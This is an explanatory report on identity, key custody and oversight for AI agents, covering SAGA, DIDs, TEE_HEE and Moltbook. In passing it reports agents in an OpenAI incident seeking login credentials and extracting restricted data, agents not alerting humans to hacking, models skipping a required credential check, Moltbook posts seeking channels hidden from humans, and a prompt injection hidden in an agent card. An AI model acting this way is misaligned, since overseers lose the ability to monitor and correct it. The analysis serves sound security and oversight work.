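Separate keys for each customer or zone limit how many identities a thief can forge. Oracle's cloud service requires each customer to have its own key pair. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but the separation failed in the Storm-0558 attack because the email service didn't enforce it. An operator that follows AWS's advice on trust zones therefore has to make sure that every recipient rejects valid signatures from the wrong zone. In July 2026 Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) put "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7 per cent, but Storm-0558 needed only one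 key that worked across a boundary.

Where it can, Google records each credential it issues in a database and checks that database when someone presents one, so security doesn't depend entirely on the key staying secret. A forged credential fails this check even if its signature is valid, because Google has no record of issuing it. An operator could do the same for agents by having the worker's software look up the deletion order in the signing service's records. A thief would then need to alter the records as well as steal the key. The Board notes that this method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider to identify their users, which makes it least available where agents deal with other companies.

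The Board found that at least one major cloud provider already used each of the measures it recommended, and that any of them would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Storm-0558 is therefore good evidence against relying on a single, old, poorly guarded key, but weaker evidence against operators holding keys in general.

### Agents with different operators

Suppose the coordinator now sends an order to a supplier's agent. The supplier's software can check the signature, but it isn't set up to trust the company that issued the coordinator's certificate. Under SPIFFE, the two companies can exchange their root public keys. Evertrust, a certificate vendor, says a server accepts workloads from another domain only after its administrators configure it to do so and import that domain's keys.

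Separate agreements between pairs of companies suit a company with a few regular suppliers. If 50 companies all wanted their agents to deal with one another, they would need 1,225 agreements, one for each pair. Third-party registries are one proposed way to avoid needing so many.

Under the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes a card that lets other agents find it without a prior agreement. The card lists the agent's skills, its address and the kinds of credentials it accepts, according to *A2A security*, a guide from Tyk, which sells gateway software. Tyk advises clients to reject unsigned cards from public agents and to check the signer's key against a trusted registry or a chain of certificates. Clients can also remember the key and ask a person to review any new card signed with a different one. This helps when an attacker replaces the card of an agent that others already rely on.

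The signature covers only the card, so each later message needs its own credentials. In Tyk's payment example, the agent uses a token that expires after about 60 seconds and works only for that kind of task. The signature also does not show that the agent is honest. Tyk gives the example of a summarising agent whose description ends with an instruction to forward the whole conversation to an outside address. If the agent's operator wrote that line, the card's signature will still be valid.

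A company that accepts another operator's certificates relies on that operator's security. In a comment on Fisher and Galluzzo's post, a reader from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the infrastructure, staff and key management behind it. These dependencies accumulate when one company's agent calls another's, which may call a third. The Storm-0558 attack supports the argument, since the State Department could do little about a key that Microsoft had failed to retire.

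NIST has postponed work on external agents from untrusted sources. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, proposed a project to demonstrate agent identity inside companies first, where operators have more control. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk scheduled for November. That month NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, offered a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" there stands for "Super Intelligence"), and was still inviting more. The draft project description was still to come.

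### Who checks the operator

Everything in this design depends on the operator, which issues the identities, runs the signing service and keeps the logs. Its customers may have little else to rely on. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that Storm-0558 had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its system fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. It didn't correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Until then, customers had reason to think that Microsoft had found the flaw that exposed the key.

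Better access to logs would help. The Board recommends that cloud providers supply security logs as part of the basic service, record all access to private keys, and keep those records for at least two years after a key expires. The State Department's discovery shows how useful a good log can be to a customer. But the Board also heard that few organisations analysed that log closely and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

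Outside investigators have a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts it gave them. If OpenAI's executor had signed and chained its records, and someone outside the company had held the hashes from before the incident, the investigators could have checked for deletions themselves. They still couldn't have detected an action that the executor never recorded.

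An operator that holds an agent's key can also sign with it. Suppose a company rents an agent from a cloud provider that holds the key, and the agent's signature appears on an order to sell the company's shares. The company may deny that the agent sent the order. The signature can't settle the dispute, because the provider could have made it, and the provider also owns the log that might show who requested it. The company has to trust the provider or find a way to keep the key out of the provider's hands. The problem matters less when a company runs its own agents, since it is usually answerable for the order whether an employee or an agent sent it.

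## The case for keys held by the agent or its owner alone

The main argument for sole custody, where only one party can use a key, is non-repudiation, meaning that the party can't credibly deny its signatures. This fails as soon as anyone else can use the key. A company that rents an agent can therefore keep the agent's private key on its own hardware, out of the cloud provider's reach. If the agent's signature appears on an order to sell shares, the company can't blame the provider, and the broker has good evidence of where the order came from.

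Competing companies have another reason to want sole custody. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's, each company may object to the other, or a shared intermediary, issuing identities for its agents. Chapman (2026) argues for encryption that intermediaries can't undo and evidence that neither side can later deny in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, a proposal on the IETF's site.

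Sole custody also limits the damage from a theft like Storm-0558's if each agent has its own key, because the thief can then impersonate only one agent. But many owners guard their machines less well than a large cloud provider does, and a flaw in widely used agent software could expose thousands of keys at once.

An owner (the person or company the agent acts for) who holds the agent's key can sign as the agent, replace the key or take it away. If only the agent holds the key, the owner can do none of these. A broker that receives an order from a company's agent doesn't need the key kept from the company, because the company is answerable for the order whether it or its agent signed. Keeping the key from the owner helps only people who need to know whether the agent itself acted.

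### Names made from public keys

A self-certifying identifier needs no certificate authority to tie a key to a name, because the name is computed from the key. Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, an Internet-Draft from June, propose such names for agents. The agent makes a key pair and passes the public key, P, through two hash functions:

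identifier = context || base32(ripemd160(sha256(P)))

The hash is 160 bits long, which Base32 encodes as 32 characters of 5 bits each. The context is a prefix that shows the type of key. One agent in the draft is called `1exq5yqbl6l48pf0fu7juhltjkrbu2rxf`.

Suppose the worker already knows the coordinator by an identifier like this. The coordinator sends its public key along with the signed deletion order. The worker hashes the key, confirms that the result matches the identifier, and uses the key to check the signature. To pass as the coordinator, an impostor would have to find another key with the same hash, which would take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts.

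The hash must be long enough that an attacker can't find another key that matches it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also names agents by the hash of their public key, but its simulation shortens the hash to 64 bits. Finding a match would take about 2⁶⁴ (18 billion billion) attempts, which a well-funded attacker could manage. The paper says a real deployment would use all 256 bits.

A self-certifying name also keeps an impostor from claiming an agent's name first, as could have happened to CDA23. But the worker still has to learn which identifier belongs to the coordinator, because anyone can generate a valid one and claim to be the coordinator.

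Duda and colleagues therefore treat identity and trust as separate problems. For trust, they mainly use the internet's domain name system. The company that provides an agent publishes the agent's identifier, public key and description under its own domain, and signs the records. A recipient that trusts the company can then decide to trust its agents. This gives up some of the independence that sole custody was meant to provide. The draft makes providers responsible for their agents, and warns that anyone who steals a domain's signing keys could publish false records. The thief could add fake agents to the company's list, but couldn't attach a new key to an existing identifier as long as recipients check the hash.

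The draft also describes a version that uses IPFS, a peer-to-peer network for storing files, instead of domains. The agent puts its description in a file and signs a record that links its name to the file. Only someone with the private key can change the description, by publishing a new file and signing a record with a higher sequence number. A recipient who has never heard of the agent still needs another party's endorsement, so the draft lets providers add their signatures to the file.

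### Identifiers that survive a change of key

A new key has a different hash, so an agent with a self-certifying name can't change its key and keep the name. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026), another individual proposal on the IETF's site, accepts this for short-lived agents, which can just take a new identity. An agent that has spent a year building up customers would lose a lot more.

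A decentralized identifier, or DID, can stay the same when the key changes because it points to a document that lists the current public keys. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that keeps these documents on a distributed ledger, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. Only the holder of an agent's private key can update its document. The agent can therefore replace its key without asking a certificate authority, and others can look up the new one.

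The document doesn't show who the agent is or what it may do, so the agent collects verifiable credentials, which are statements about it signed by someone else. In the prototype's design, a new agent starts with a basic credential that shows little more than that it is an agent. It presents this credential to another agent in the same company, and that agent issues a fuller one describing the new agent's role.

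To deal with an agent at a second company, the new agent puts the fuller credential in a message and signs the message with its own key. The recipient looks up the agent's and the issuer's public keys on the ledger and uses them to check the agent's signature on the message and the issuer's on the credential. It then decides whether it trusts the issuer.

The two companies don't need a common authority to hand out keys, but they need a ledger that both accept. The prototype used a test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia. The companies also have to trust each other's issuers, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open how agents would learn which issuers are trustworthy. An issuer's key is also worth stealing, since a thief could use it to issue false credentials for any number of agents.

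The experiment also tested whether language models could manage the procedure themselves. Software tools did the cryptography, while four OpenAI models, from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, decided what to send and when. GPT-4.1 completed nearly all the exchanges between companies, but often failed to get a credential within one of the two companies. Some models dropped or misspelled a field while copying a credential, which made the signature invalid. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough to issue a credential, although their instructions required checking both.

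Newer models would probably make fewer copying errors. The skipped check is more worrying, because an attacker could try to persuade an agent to skip it. The researchers plan to have ordinary software pass the credentials along and leave the model to decide, for example, which ones to share.

The researchers describe these identities as "self-controlled", but the prototype stored each private key in an ordinary file that the machine's administrator could have copied. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly defines the owner of a decentralized identifier as the subject that controls the private key, which doesn't settle whether an agent or a person controls it in practice. *AgentDID* (2026) distinguishes the two roles more clearly by having a controller register the identifier and the agent sign with a separate operational key pair. If the controller can still update the identifier's document,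 it can replace the agent's key after a leak.

### TEE_HEE, an agent that locked out its makers

Keeping a key from an agent's own makers takes special hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected area where a program can run without the machine's administrator being able to read or change it. TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X, ran in one. It launched on 29 October 2024, according to Phala, which publishes the software it ran on. Its makers, from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots, wanted to prove that no person was writing its posts.

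Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains how an agent's makers gave it control of its own Ethereum key and X account. The agent's program generated the Ethereum key inside the protected environment and never sent it out. The X account was harder, because people already knew its password. The makers gave the program the passwords for X and for an email account. The program confirmed that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password. It then changed the X password, linked X to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. After that, only the program could log in.

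To prove this to outsiders, the hardware produced an attestation, a signed statement that anyone can trace to a public key belonging to Intel, the processor's maker. The attestation contains a hash of the whole virtual machine and its settings, and shows whether the firmware is a secure version. It also contains the name of the X account, which the program supplies only after it has taken over the account. A sceptic can read the published code, build the same virtual machine and compare the hashes.

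An attestation shows which code ran, so it is little use to someone who can't inspect that code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that a language model in a protected environment could review a company's secret code and publish only a score. People would then have to trust the model's review.

TEE_HEE's makers could still turn off the machine at any time, and seven days after launch the program was due to print the account's credentials in a log so that they could take the account back. The language model ran outside that machine, through a service called OpenRouter, and Nous Research says the design relied on that service to run the model faithfully. Someone in control of the service could have written the posts without knowing any password. The attestation was therefore good evidence that only the program could use the account during that week, but weaker evidence that a model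 had written the posts.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) cites TEE_HEE as a demonstration that hardware can lock out an agent's developers for a set period. The developers gave up the power to post in the agent's name but could still stop it, and anyone could read its posts.

### Demand for private channels

AgentDM is a commercial service that carries messages between agents, including agents with different owners. The service gives each agent a name and an access key, and every message passes through its server. AgentDM says it does not monitor or moderate content: "Payloads are never inspected for any purpose." A March 2026 description of the service said agents could coordinate ["without human intervention"]. The company has since added a link to Slack, a workplace chat program, where people can watch their agents' conversations and join in.

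AgentDM does not offer sole custody. Its product description doesn't mention any encryption that would stop the company from reading messages, so users have to rely on the company's promise not to. The company could probably also send messages in an agent's name, because recipients learn the sender's name from the server.

*xmit*, a small open-source messenger for agents, has a stronger design. It encrypts and signs each message on the owner's machine, so the relay can neither read messages nor forge them. The owner can do both, because the keys are in a file on that machine.

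Larger organisations are working on similar systems. Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0* specifies end-to-end encrypted messaging between agents, and AGNTCY (2026), a project that builds agent infrastructure, says agents' messages must stay confidential even when they cross untrusted networks. These aims are as ordinary as a company's wish to keep its email private from its internet provider. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, points out that even when messages are encrypted, an observer can see which agents contact each other, when and how often. Because agents' addresses often indicate what they do, this pattern may reveal what they are working on.

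On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, some posters asked for privacy from humans. In one post quoted by The Blaze, the poster complained of having to "perform for an audience" and proposed encrypted messaging that neither the server nor humans could read. One agent claimed to have built such a platform, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes a poster's complaint that "the humans are screenshotting us", which led other agents to suggest creating a language of their own.

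It is unclear how many of these posts came from agents acting on their own. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some people seemed to be role-playing as AI. A security flaw also let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

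*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to try to separate agents from people. Most agents on Moltbook ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours would score about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but would score 1.3. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent were autonomous and 55 per cent human-influenced by this measure.

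Li rated the evidence on who started the talk of secret languages as mixed. Of Li's topics, this is the closest to the requests for encryption. Li couldn't classify the account that first raised it. After a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents, the topic's share of posts fell from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent, a much smaller drop than for anti-human manifestos.

The method is also uncertain. An agent might post irregularly because it reacts to events, and a person can schedule posts. Li uses the shutdown to validate the test, but gives conflicting accounts of whether the autonomous or the human-influenced agents came back first.

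The Moltbook posts are therefore weak evidence that agents want to escape human observation, though they show that people saw a market for private channels. If owners held the keys, signatures would not have shown whether an owner or an agent wrote a post, since either could sign it. Hardware like TEE_HEE's would have helped, but a person could still have told the agent what to write.

### Lost keys, stolen keys and persuaded models

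If an owner loses the only copy of a key, nobody can restore it. An agent with a self-certifying name then has to take a new name and convince everyone it deals with that it is the same agent. An owner who uses a decentralized identifier can name a deputy in the identifier's document and could allow the deputy to replace a lost key. But the deputy could then also take over the identity, so the owner would no longer have sole control.

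Theft is harder to deal with, because nobody else can tell the thief from the owner. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes a way for an agent to compute a new key from its old one, but warns that this doesn't solve theft, since the thief can compute the new key too. Duda and colleagues say that expiry dates on an agent's IPFS records allow it to change or revoke keys, but anyone with the private key, including a thief, can sign a new record with a later date. The paper on *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* leaves out key replacement on the grounds that none of the attacks it considers requires it.

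Prakash has a better answer for agents whose names belong to a domain. The domain's owner publishes a list of valid keys and can remove a stolen one, which also invalidates the permissions signed with it. Recipients must not rely on a saved copy of the list for more than five minutes. Removing a key works only if they follow that rule, and the scheme lets whoever controls the domain replace an agent's key. An agent whose name is just its key has no such list, so its owner has to warn each recipient separately.

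Another defence is to split the key among several machines that can sign only by working together, so that a thief has to break into more than one. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* suggests this but does not build it.

If only the agent holds its keys, overseers can still stop it by turning off its hardware, provided they can find and reach it. But if that hardware holds the only key to the agent's money, the money may be lost too. A court could order the owner to hand over the key, but the owner could not comply without a way to extract it.

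Exclusive control also doesn't stop an injected message from making the model misuse its key, or reveal it if the model can read it. TEE_HEE's program never included the key in requests to outside services, so the model couldn't reveal it, but the program would still have published a post prompted by an injected message. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identifier while running a compromised model. Attestation can detect a replaced model if the model runs inside the protected environment, but *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no current credential can show whether someone has manipulated an agent's reasoning.

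An owner can limit the damage an agent can do by keeping the main key and giving the agent a key with narrower authority. Under Prakash's protocol, the owner signs a token that lists the tools the agent may use, sets a spending limit and should expire within an hour. The spending limit applies to each token, and recipients don't add up what the agent has spent, so an agent with a $100 token could make several $100 purchases unless the platform keeps a running total. If the agent alone holds the main key, it can sign itself a new token with a higher limit.

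## The case for a third party that registers agents

When a supplier's agent receives a large order from an unfamiliar agent, a self-certifying identifier would show which key signed the order, but not which company will pay for it. If the buyer is a fraud, the supplier can block its agent, but that agent can keep ordering from anyone who hasn't heard about the fraud. Supporters of registration want an intermediary to record who is responsible for each agent, so that strangers can look it up and an agent can be cut off everywhere at once.

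Sharif (2026) argues in *Agent Identity Framework* that a recipient has no basis for accepting a signature made with a key that an agent generated for itself while running. OpenAI's agents generated their keys this way. In April 2026 Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents and found that 99.4 per cent had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection.

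### How SAGA introduces two agents

Most designs for such a registry have not been built, but *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) implements and tests one. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of people and their agents. A person signs up with an email address and a passphrase, an outside identity service confirms that they are human, and a certificate authority certifies their public key. For each agent, the person then generates keys and uploads a signed record of the agent's name, network address and public keys. The Provider checks the record and signs it too. The private keys stay with the agent on the person's device.

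The person also uploads a batch of one-time public keys, each good for one introduction, and a policy on who may contact the agent. Each rule pairs a pattern of agent names with the number of introductions allowed. In one example, any calendar agent at company.com may have 10 introductions but Alice's may have 15, because the most specific rule applies. The Provider turns away agents that match no rule.

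To reach the supplier's agent, the buyer's agent asks the Provider, which checks the supplier's policy and how many introductions the buyer has left. If the request passes, the Provider sends back the supplier's signed record and one of the supplier's one-time keys. The buyer's agent checks the signatures and opens an encrypted connection directly to the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent checks the buyer's certificate and the Provider's signature on the buyer's record.

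The two agents then compute a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each combines its own private key with the other's public key. In an example with small numbers, both use the prime 23 and the base 5. The supplier's one-time private key is 6 and the buyer's long-term private key is 15, which gives these public keys:

5⁶ mod 23 = 8 (supplier)

5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19 (buyer)

The supplier raises 19 to the power 6, the buyer raises 8 to the power 15, and they get the same remainder:

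19⁶ mod 23 = 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

The Provider has seen 8 and 19 but neither private key. SAGA uses different arithmetic and far larger numbers, so the Provider can't feasibly work out the secret.

The supplier uses the secret to encrypt an access token, which contains a random value, the issue and expiry times, a maximum number of requests and the buyer's public key. The buyer attaches the token to each request, and the supplier checks it without consulting the Provider. When the token expires or the buyer reaches the maximum number of requests, the buyer has to ask for another introduction. Someone who steals only the token can't use it, because the supplier compares the public key in the token with the sender's.

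### What the Provider can read, block and forge

Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but may study any information it receives. The table shows how much of each of the five powers the Provider has.

| Power | What the Provider can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | See agents' owners, addresses and contact policies, and who asks to contact whom | Read the messages, which go directly between agents in encrypted form |
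| Blocking messages | Refuse an introduction | Intercept requests made with a token that is still valid |
| Revoking an identity | Deactivate an agent, at its owner's request | Recall tokens that other agents have already issued to it |
| Giving orders in its own name | Nothing, since the protocol gives it no such role | Make an agent act on its instructions |
| Sending messages in an agent's name | Nothing, if a separate body certifies keys | Sign with the agent's or the owner's private key |

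The last row depends on who runs the certificate authority. The protocol calls for an outside authority, but the prototype's authority was part of the Provider. The Provider could therefore have certified a false key and registered a false agent under an owner's name.

The threat model also covers registered agents that break the rules, legitimate agents that an attacker has hijacked, and agents that copy themselves or lend out their keys. Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks. Seven failed outright, including attempts to connect without a token, to use another agent's token and to register an agent without a human. In the eighth, a hostile agent with a valid token could send requests until the token ran out. An agent that copies itself gains no new permissions, because the copy has the same keys and identity.

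Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026), in slides for a conference talk also titled *SAGA*, report computer-checked proofs that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their communication secret. They state that it is not meant to defend against prompt injection. A buyer agent hijacked this way would still send its orders with a valid token.

SAGA adds little delay. For *m* requests with tokens that allow *Q* requests each, the total is

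(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × *m*/*Q*, with *m*/*Q* rounded up

The 7 milliseconds cover only the cryptography. If the round trip takes 150 ms and each token allows 10 requests, 100 requests are delayed by a total of 1.57 seconds, or about 16 ms each. Syros and colleagues also had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, file an expense report and write a blog post. They estimate that SAGA added 0.165 seconds to these tasks, which took between 28 seconds and six minutes, so the overhead was less than 0.6 per cent of the running time.

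SAGA's share of task time has grown as models have become faster. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, two of whom helped design SAGA, ran similar tasks with newer models and a more widely distributed Provider. Scheduling a meeting took about 9 seconds, and SAGA added a third of a second, or 3.5 per cent.

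Longer-lasting tokens reduce the delay and let the Provider serve more agents, up to about 270 million by Syros and colleagues' measurements, but they also make it slower to cut off an agent. The 2025 paper suggests at one point that an agent's tokens stop working when its owner deactivates it. But the supplier checks tokens by itself, and the protocol as described has no step for notifying the supplier of a deactivation, so a fraudulent buyer could keep using its tokens until they expired.

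A larger gap is that only an agent's owner can ask to have it deactivated. If the owner is the fraudster, each victim has to block the agent separately, just as they would without a registry. To cut the agent off everywhere, the Provider would need the authority to expel it and a procedure for deciding when to do so.

### Showing whom an agent acts for

A contact policy determines who may reach the supplier, but not what the buyer's agent may agree to on its owner's behalf. In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that a third party should be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. They call this authenticated delegation.

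Their design extends OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one service through an account with another. A purchasing manager logs in to an OpenID provider, registers the buying agent there and issues a delegation token that permits, for instance, orders up to a certain value. The agent presents the token with its order, and the supplier verifies it with the OpenID provider.

The credential can also list what the agent can't do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can't process video, so it misses a specialist's recorded comments and makes a diagnosis from the text alone. A credential that listed this limit could have prompted the portal to request human review.

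Alan Chan, one of the paper's authors, had worked on earlier proposals for agent IDs. According to Syros and colleagues, these IDs would track an AI system together with its initial user and its context window, the text the model is working from. Linked IDs would help investigators trace misuse, and the context could reveal attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. It could also expose a user's private conversation to whoever inspects the ID. South and colleagues consider authenticated delegation easier to verify than a simple ID because it ties the agent to a verified person and explicit permissions.

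An agent passport is a similar signed credential. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), an individual proposal on the IETF's site last revised in September, pairs the passport with a separately signed record of the person or organisation the agent represents. An agent can pass authority to another agent but can't widen it in any of seven respects, which include spending, duration and whether actions can be reversed. An agent with a $1,000 limit could let a helper spend $200, but not $2,000. If the company revokes the first agent's authority, everything that depends on it becomes invalid too. The draft also covers total spending across all the agents under one delegation, which Prakash's protocol leaves to each platform.

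Chan and colleagues' IDs would help investigators work out what an agent did and for whom, whereas Pidlisnyi's passport is mainly for deciding whether an agent may act now. The draft warns that a valid signature doesn't prove that a recorded event happened, or that the agent had no other way to act.

These schemes also differ in when the recipient has to contact the issuer. Sharif's framework, which also uses passports, lets a supplier check one offline with the issuer's public key. The issuer doesn't learn about the deal, but the supplier may not learn that the issuer revoked the passport an hour ago. Under Pidlisnyi's rules, software has to recheck an agent's authority before each action and can't treat it as active if its revocation status is unknown. This makes revocation more reliable, but a failure of the service that reports revocations could halt every agent that depends on it.

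### What Moltbook kept in its database

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, was in effect a registry, since it issued each agent's credentials and kept a list of owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the cloud security company's researchers got into Moltbook's database in January 2026, within minutes of starting to look. The site's public code contained a type of database key that is normally safe to publish, but Moltbook had not set up the rules that limit what people can do with it.

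The database contained about 1.5 million API tokens, one for each agent. These were bearer tokens, meaning Moltbook treated anyone who sent one as the agent it belonged to. Anyone who copied a token from the database could post and send messages as that agent. The researchers could also read 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords or keys for other services.

A thief could not have used a registry of public keys to impersonate agents, because each agent would have signed its requests with a private key that stayed on its own machine. Moltbook could also have stored only hashes of the tokens, as SAGA does with passphrases. A stolen database would then have been of little use, but an intruder on the server could still have copied the tokens as agents sent them.

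Moltbook also let outsiders change its database, which public keys alone would not have prevented. After Moltbook's first fix, Wiz could still edit posts, and changed one to prove it. An intruder with the same access to a registry could replace an agent's public key with their own. SAGA guards against this by having the owner sign the agent's keys. A substitute key then fails the signature check, as long as a separate authority certifies the owner's key.

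Moltbook took about three hours from the first message to close all the holes that Wiz reported. But a registry of verified owners would also have shown readers who was behind the posts. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and anyone could register more with a simple script. In *Lessons from Moltbook*, Tran (2026) warns that one person can use many agents to fake a consensus and then deny owning them. That is harder if each agent's name includes its owner's, as in SAGA. Registration, like a signature, would not reveal whether a model or a person wrote a post, since SAGA checks only that the owner is human.

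### The power to exclude

SAGA's original threat model assumes that the Provider follows the rules. Laws and colleagues gave an attacker control of part of it and carried out 16 attacks. A compromised Provider could discard a person's registration while confirming that it had succeeded, or admit people without checking their identity. It could also ignore an owner's request to deactivate a rogue agent, or let through agents that a contact policy should have blocked. A person could be locked out permanently, because each person may have only one account and a corrupted record could occupy it.

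The most secure remedy is to run several copies of the Provider that have to agree on each operation. Tolerating *f* malicious copies takes 3*f* + 1 copies in total, so tolerating one takes four. This remedy cut the Provider's capacity for the most common requests to about 1 per cent of the original. A less secure method, in which the cloud operator compares the requests that reach the Provider with the changes in its database, kept about 95 per cent.

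Users can also audit the Provider themselves by sending test requests to which they know the right answer. They might, for example, deactivate an agent of their own and then try to contact it. The expected time until they catch a cheating Provider is

*δ* / (1 − (1 − *αq*)ᵐ)

where *δ* is the time between rounds of checks, *m* is the number of checks in a round, *α* is the probability that the Provider cheats on a given request, and *q* is the probability that a check detects it. With four checks every 15 seconds, a Provider that cheats on 30 per cent of requests, and checks that always detect cheating, the answer is about 20 seconds. In the tests, auditing left the Provider with about 85 per cent of its capacity.

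The formula assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. A Provider that wants to shut out one competitor can serve all the auditors correctly, so *α* is zero for them and they detect nothing. The competitor can test its own access but may find it hard to convince others that it was shut out. The cloud operator's comparison would catch this cheating unless the operator is involved in it.

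None of these methods helps if the registry's operator openly decides to exclude someone, because every copy will apply the decision. Separate organisations could run the copies, much as several holders can share a split key, so that none could exclude anyone alone. Excluded people would also need an explanation and a way to appeal, which are matters for law or contracts rather than the protocol.

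### A record of who deals with whom

SAGA's Provider can't read messages, but it receives every request for an introduction. If each token allows 10 requests, two agents in regular contact must return to the Provider at least once every 10 requests. Agents' names include their owners' email addresses, so the Provider can tell which people are dealing with one another and roughly how often. Dangol's point that patterns of contact can reveal what agents are working on applies here too.

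An investigator could use this record after a fraud to find everyone the buyer's agent had approached, but it would also be valuable to a competitor or a government. Laws and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies don't stop a compromised Provider from leaking private data. Running more copies of the Provider may make leaks more likely, since each copy holds the data. Monitoring has a similar drawback, because the monitor has to see people's and agents' unencrypted requests to the Provider.

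Longer-lasting tokens would give the Provider a less detailed record but would delay the cut-off. South and colleagues' design involves the same trade-off. A supplier that checks a delegation token with the OpenID provider gets current information, but the provider learns that the buyer's agent is dealing with that supplier.

### Who should run the registry

Sharif leaves open whether a company, a commercial service or a public body should issue passports. South and colleagues suggest that an AI vendor could register agents automatically when customers create them. This would be convenient, but the vendor would be vouching for its own customers and might be reluctant to expel a large one. A public body would have less of a commercial conflict of interest, and its decisions could be appealed in court. But it would give a government the record of who deals with whom, and companies in other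 countries might not accept the body's decisions.

There is also no agreed standard. Pidlisnyi notes that the IETF has no working group dedicated to agent identity, although its group on workload identity has one document about agents. Many individual proposals are in circulation, and Fane (2026) had to add a prefix to the protocol's name in *OpenA2A AIP* because other drafts, including Prakash's, already used the abbreviation AIP.

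Competition between registries would limit each one's power. Syros and colleagues say SAGA could support more than one Provider, but someone would first have to design a way for them to work together. A company wrongly excluded from one registry could then join another, but so could a fraudster. Registries could keep fraudsters out by honouring one another's expulsions, but a wrongly expelled company would then be shut out of them all.

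## The case for overseers who can read all traffic between agents

A registry can show an investigator that a buyer's agent contacted a supplier's agent 40 times, but not what the two agreed. On the strictest view of oversight, overseers should be able to inspect every conversation held by agents that act for people. Owners have to answer for their agents' deals, so they need to be able to find out how the agents made them.

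Messages can also reveal a plan before agents carry it out. According to Wijk and colleagues, one of OpenAI's agents came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face at about 08:00 UTC on 9 July 2026 and raised it on the message board, prompting other agents to look for login credentials. One of them posted working credentials at about 09:40 the next day. An agent first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July. Someone reading the board could have had nearly two days' warning. OpenAI also says that agents that share discoveries can combine weaknesses into an attack that defenders would miss if they assessed each weakness separately.

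Overseers also can't count on agents to report one another. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, and found between three and six, none of which did so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another asked for "urgent containment" on the message board instead of telling a person.

### What developers tell their models

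Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives an instance of Claude that directs others the authority of an operator or user over them. Whatever they send back counts as information, and the directing instance doesn't have to obey any instructions in it. In the database example, the worker should therefore give weight to the coordinator's order, but not vice versa. An agent that represents someone else has no authority over Claude. Claude should be courteous to it if it is courteous in return, and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent.

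Anthropic also tells Claude to doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a request to pause really is from the company, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement. When a user's message includes text attributed to the operator or Anthropic, Claude can be less wary of instructions to be more cautious than of instructions to do something it otherwise wouldn't. By the same reasoning, an agent on the July board would have needed less proof to accept a HOLD than a GO, although a false HOLD can still stop useful work.

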